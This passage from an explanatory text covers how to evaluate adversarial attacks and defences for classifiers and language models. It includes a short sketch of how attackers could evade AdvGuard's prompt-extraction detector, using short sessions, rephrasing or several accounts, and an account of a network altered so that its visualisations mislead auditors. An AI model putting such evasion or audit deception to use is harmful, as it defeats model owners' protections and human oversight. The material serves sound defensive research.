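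It is also odd that AdvGuard did better on unfamiliar families than in the main test, though the leave-one-out test was simpler because it supplied ready-made groups, half of them attacks. In the main test, one query in ten belonged to an attack. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of these, with false alarms on up to 3.4% of ordinary queries.

A large number of test cases can also create false confidence. Each round used about 2,000 groups of queries, but the sample size for predicting performance on new families is four. Even if future families came at random from the same pool, a detector that catches only 47% of families would pass four tests in a row 5% of the time. With 12 families, a detector that catches 78% would pass every test 5% of the time.

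Nayan and colleagues describe attacks that might evade the detector. An attacker could extract the prompt in a short session, since group analysis starts only after 30 related queries. Attackers could also rephrase each query thoroughly or spread the queries over several accounts, though the researchers argue that this would take more queries and make extraction less efficient. Either method would remove the property that the four tested families share, so it would test the detector much better than a fifth family of repeated questions.

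### Finding out which families are relatives

In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to detect altered photographs of faces. They trained it on one of eight attacks and tested it on all eight, a design that shows which attacks resemble one another. This is the reverse of leaving one family out of training. The table shows the detector's accuracy for four of the attacks. FGSM is the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, TIFGSM is a variant designed to transfer better, and TIPIM was made for face images.

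| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.95% | 99.80% | 98.39% | 94.47% |
| PGD | 99.84% | 99.82% | 99.23% | 96.51% |
| TIFGSM | 98.45% | 98.33% | 99.78% | 99.09% |
| TIPIM | 98.84% | 98.13% | 99.34% | 99.50% |

All eight attacks follow the gradient to make faint changes, and several are small modifications of FGSM. A detector trained on either FGSM or PGD detects both almost perfectly, so for this purpose they are one family. TIPIM is more distinct. The detector trained on FGSM misclassified 5.5% of the images in the TIPIM test, and its macro-F1, which weights altered and unaltered images equally, was only 84.4%.

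A leave-one-out test would probably have missed this weakness. If only TIPIM were held out, TIFGSM would still be in the training data, and training on TIFGSM alone gives 99.09% on TIPIM. The lower figures appear only when both attacks are left out of training.

A developer can use a table like this to choose which attack families to leave out of training. If training on one family gives nearly full protection against another, the developer should group the two and leave out the whole group. The grouping depends on the defence, because two families can look identical to a detector that measures similarity between queries and very different to one that analyses their wording.

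Even then, the developer has chosen from attacks that already exist. A harder test is to freeze the defence, explain to outsiders how it works, and ask them to write a family of attacks that gets past it. Outsiders attacking AdvGuard would probably start by opening a second account.

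## What a set of probes leaves unknown

If pasting a traffic light onto a picture of a bee makes a classifier label it "fly", the classifier can clearly make that mistake. The claim that it has learned to treat coloured circles as evidence for flies is much stronger. It assumes that the altered picture still showed a bee, that the circles caused the error, and that they would have a similar effect in untested pictures. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, though most can be checked.

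### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a prober pastes a traffic light into 300 randomly chosen photographs and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The prober can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is roughly

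$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that fewer than one photograph in a million fails would take about 3 million trials.

This limit applies only to photographs chosen the same way, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 100 inputs, an attacker who knows the weights can flip the answer on the first attempt. If each input is instead changed by the same small amount in a random direction, the answer flips only when at least 81 of the 100 changes lower the score. The chance of that is about one in seven billion, so even 300 million random trials would probably not flip the answer.

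The formula doesn't apply to failed attacks either. 300 failed runs of PGD may all have failed for the same reason, such as a misleading gradient, and a different method might succeed immediately.

### How weak attacks create false assurance

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. One method trained the classifier to put attacks in an extra class. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of attacks made on the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average. Against attacks tailored to each method, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

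Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 defences they tested from leading conferences, without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

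The problem persists with a defence examined in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The defence gives every class a dummy partner. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", and the program then converts that answer back to "cat". AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, searches for changes that make any other class score higher than "cat".

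For example, a picture might have logits of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". If an attack changes the first two to 1 and 4, "cat" no longer has the highest score, but the final answer is still "cat". The attack causes an error only if "dog" scores higher than both. Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers the scores for "cat" and "dummy cat" together. It reduced the measured accuracy of a leading defence of this kind on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

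On one version of the defence, Yu and colleagues brought accuracy down to 35.60% in 100 steps. AutoAttack takes thousands of steps but left accuracy at 56.80%, so it didn't fail for lack of computation.

A good attack can also fail because of the software that implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same limit on computation. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from any of them, across a range of permitted changes. On CIFAR-10, APGD, an improved form of PGD, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Someone using the second library could easily conclude that a weak classifier was robust.

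Independent checks have exposed many of these errors. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), later attacks broke more than 50 published defences, but there will probably be fewer such checks on large language models because attacking them takes much more computation.

### Planting a weakness to test the search

A prober can test whether an attack is strong enough by running it where an adversarial example is certain to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by giving the defended classifier a new last layer:

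1. Take an image and make many randomly altered copies, some well within the permitted distance and others exactly at the limit.
2. Run them through every layer except the last, and record the embeddings.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the slightly altered copies in one class, and the copies at the limit in another.
4. Check that it separates the two groups perfectly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
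5. Run the attack on the new classifier, starting from the original image. Every copy at the limit is a permitted change that alters the answer, so a strong attack should find one.
6. Make about as many random guesses as the attack had steps. If guessing works too, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences. In 11 cases, the attack that the defence's developers had used failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

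An attack that passes the test may still be too weak for the original classifier. The test replaces the last layer, which the dummy-class defence relies on, so an attack could pass even if the original classifier would assign the attack's inputs to the dummy class. Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual defences may need their own version of the test.

The same idea works for probes that look for features people can describe. If a prober finds no such weakness, they can plant one in a copy of the classifier and run the whole procedure again. If the procedure misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the original is little evidence that nothing is there. The planted weakness should resemble the kind the prober is looking for, since methods that found many trojans triggered by patches and objects missed every trojan triggered by an image's style.

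### Changes that a classifier wrongly ignores

An attack like PGD searches for changes that raise the loss. Suppose a classifier predicts a follicle's stage from its size and doesn't use the layers of cells that biologists go by. Adding a layer without enlarging the follicle doesn't change the loss, so nothing steers the search toward that change. The attacks will show that the classifier is sensitive to size, but not that it doesn't use the cell layers.

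Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this second fault excessive invariance. They use the word "oracle" for whatever supplies the correct label, such as a human judge. If $F$ gives the classifier's outputs and $o$ gives the oracle's label, two inputs $x$ and $x^*$ reveal excessive invariance when

$$F(x^*) = F(x) \quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*) \ne o(x)$$

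To find such pairs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. The first 1,000 are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier backwards to get a new picture.

The new picture looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the same 1,000 confidences as the first. This method could give a picture that looks like a dog all the confidences of a picture of a boat. The network classified ordinary photographs about as well as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the fault in a ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards, by using gradients to alter one image until its logits approximately matched another's.

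Researchers tested a case where the correct label is beyond dispute. They trained a classifier to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a small or a large sphere. It reached 100% accuracy, but they could move any point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the classifier's answer.

Training a classifier to resist attacks can make this fault worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the correct label. A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer under every permitted change, including any that alter the class. A developer who measures only resistance to attacks would see an improvement and miss these errors.

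### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that works on most networks and shows where in the network the information disappears. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity as another input at some stage of the network, although the two inputs differ. They made metamers as follows:

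1. Run a natural photograph through the network and record the activity at one stage.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Use gradients to change the noise until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
4. Keep the result only if the match is much closer than between two random photographs, and the network puts both images in the same class.

People then saw each metamer briefly and chose which of 16 kinds of object it showed. In one experiment, 22 people judged metamers from five standard image networks, and in another, 21 people judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. People usually recognised metamers from early stages. For metamers from the last stages, they did little better than the 6.25% expected by chance, although the networks classified these metamers about as well as the original photographs. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise.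 Two speech networks gave a similar result with spoken words.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. A network's robustness didn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 image networks the correlation was 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

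Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems specific to that network, rather than something the task requires it to ignore.

A metamer made from noise differs from the photograph in almost every respect, so it doesn't show which of the differences the model ignores would matter in practice. Passing the test also proves little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because only the original image would produce the same activity.

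A more practical check is to edit inputs in ways that should change the classifier's answer and count how often it stays the same. For example, a biologist could edit pictures of primordial follicles to add a layer of cells without making the follicles larger. If the classifier still labels most of the edited pictures "primordial", it is ignoring the property that defines the class.

### Synthesised images can mislead

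Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisations can be completely wrong about how a network treats photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that changed how one unit responded to optimised images. Part of the circuit distinguished photographs from optimised images with 99.49% accuracy. The altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but it responded to donuts in optimised images. Anyone who visualised the unit would therefore see a donut, although it ignored donuts in photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in theory use this trick to mislead an auditor.

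They then tested an ordinary version of the network for a similar problem. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate mostly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity at each layer on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

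Even a perfect visualisation shows only the inputs that make a unit's output highest and lowest. Two units might respond most strongly to the same picture of a feather, even though one responds to every feather and the other only to that picture.

Someone who predicts a unit's output on a new image by always guessing the midpoint between the unit's highest and lowest outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting visualisations can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

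These results apply less directly to feature-level patches, which cause errors in real photographs. A prober could adapt the similarity test to check a patch. They would paste in either the generated patch or a photograph of the object it seems to show, and compare the activity each causes at every layer. If the two produce similar errors but very different activity until the last few layers, the patch is poor evidence about how the network responds to the object.

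### Natural examples are often easier to interpret

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthesised images with ordinary photographs. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated one part of Inception-V1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

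A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs over synthesised images. When people saw only one example, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthesised image. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks.

The task was easy by design, because one of the two new photographs activated the network very strongly and the other very weakly. Taking the example photographs from the same collection as the test photographs probably helped too. But people who probe a classifier usually want to know how it treats photographs, so this advantage is relevant.

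Researchers often publish their clearest visualisations, so Borowski and colleagues also compared parts of the network selected as easy to interpret with parts chosen at random. People did slightly better on the selected parts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Photographs can't replace synthesised images entirely, though, because they won't reveal a trigger that is missing from the collection.

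### Who decides the correct label

Whether an attack causes an error depends on the correct label, which someone has to supply. Even a strict limit on how far an input can be changed doesn't guarantee that its correct label stays the same. In 2019 experiments, Jacobsen found changes within such limits that altered it.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) distinguishes between the classifier's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. The table shows what happens when a prober treats the person's answer as correct.

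| Classifier | Person | What the prober records |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | An error |
| Right | Wrong | An error, although the classifier is right |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | A correct answer, although both are wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | An error, but with the wrong correction |

Relying on a person's label as the correct answer can hide an attack. Suppose a doctor misreads a scan that the classifier reads correctly, and an attacker alters the scan so that the classifier agrees with the doctor. A prober who relied on the doctor's label would conclude that the change had corrected the classifier.

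The right judge depends on the task. Vadillo and colleagues note that someone may recognise a reptile without knowing its species. An ordinary participant could therefore check labels for broad classes of animal, but not for similar species of lizard. Running altered malware in a safe environment can settle whether it still does harm.

Using a language model as the judge is quicker, but it can make a defence look better than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that this can happen when a defence filters out harmful text in much the same way as the judge recognises it. The defence can then score almost perfectly, because the judge also misses any harmful text that gets past the filter.

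Qualified people may also disagree. Suppose five people label each of 100 apparently successful attacks without seeing the classifier's answer, with these invented results:

| People who chose the original label | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 or fewer | 15 |

The number of successful attacks is 60 if all five people must agree, 75 if at least four must, and 85 if a majority is enough. A prober should report all three figures, or choose the agreement rule before seeing the labels. The same people should also label the unaltered inputs, because they may disagree about some of those too.

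Some comments have no single correct label, because reasonable people can read them carefully and still disagree about whether they are toxic. In these cases, a prober can show that the classifier departs from a written policy or from the judgment of a particular group, and should say which. An attack on a comment that divides people evenly is weak evidence of a fault, whatever label the classifier gives.

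### Different features can cause the same errors

Even when the label is certain, the same error can have more than one explanation. One example is the picture of a bee and a traffic light that a classifier labels "fly". Compared with an ordinary photograph of a bee, the classifier seems too sensitive to traffic lights. But if the comparison is a photograph of a fly and a traffic light, replacing the fly with a bee should have changed the answer, so the classifier seems too insensitive to bees.

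Jacobsen and colleagues show that this holds generally. If the attacker can make changes of any size, the same misclassified input can count as either kind of fault, depending on which input it is compared with. One description suggests training the classifier to ignore traffic lights, and the other suggests training it to make better use of the features of bees.

Several features can also change together. If every successful attack adds both feature A and feature B, at least four explanations fit. The table shows what each predicts when a prober adds the features separately.

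| Which feature changes the answer | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Only B | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| Either one | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Only the combination | Changes | Stays | Stays |

A thousand more attacks that added both features wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but two further tests would. The most useful next probe is one where the remaining explanations predict different results.

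The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that can each be present or absent form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. A prober can seldom test every combination, and has to assume that most have no special effect. The classifier's behavior could also depend on a feature that nobody thought to test, or on interference among many unrelated features.

If a rule correctly predicts a classifier's errors on new photographs, a developer can use it to find and fix those errors, even if another rule would have made the same predictions. The developer should be more careful about applying the rule to a different kind of input, where the two rules might disagree.

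### What to report

Readers can judge many of these problems for themselves if they know how the prober worked. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers on breaking defences usually describe only the attack that finally succeeded. That leaves out how the researchers found it and what else they tried. A report on a set of probes should state:

- **Search space:** the inputs the prober started from, the changes allowed, the access to the classifier, and the software and settings used.
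- **Number of attempts:** all the attacks, restarts and queries, including failures, and whether the success rate is an average or counts the best attempt on each input. If the search found nothing, the report should also say whether it could find a planted weakness.
- **Selection:** how many attacks and rules the prober considered, how they chose the ones shown, and whether they tested those on new inputs.
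- **Controls:** results for unaltered inputs, for irrelevant changes of the same size, and for edits that should change the answer, along with who judged the labels and how often they disagreed.
- **Predictions made in advance:** each rule, the result it predicted, and what would have counted against it, with a dated record. The report should include the predictions that failed, as Khan and P's did.
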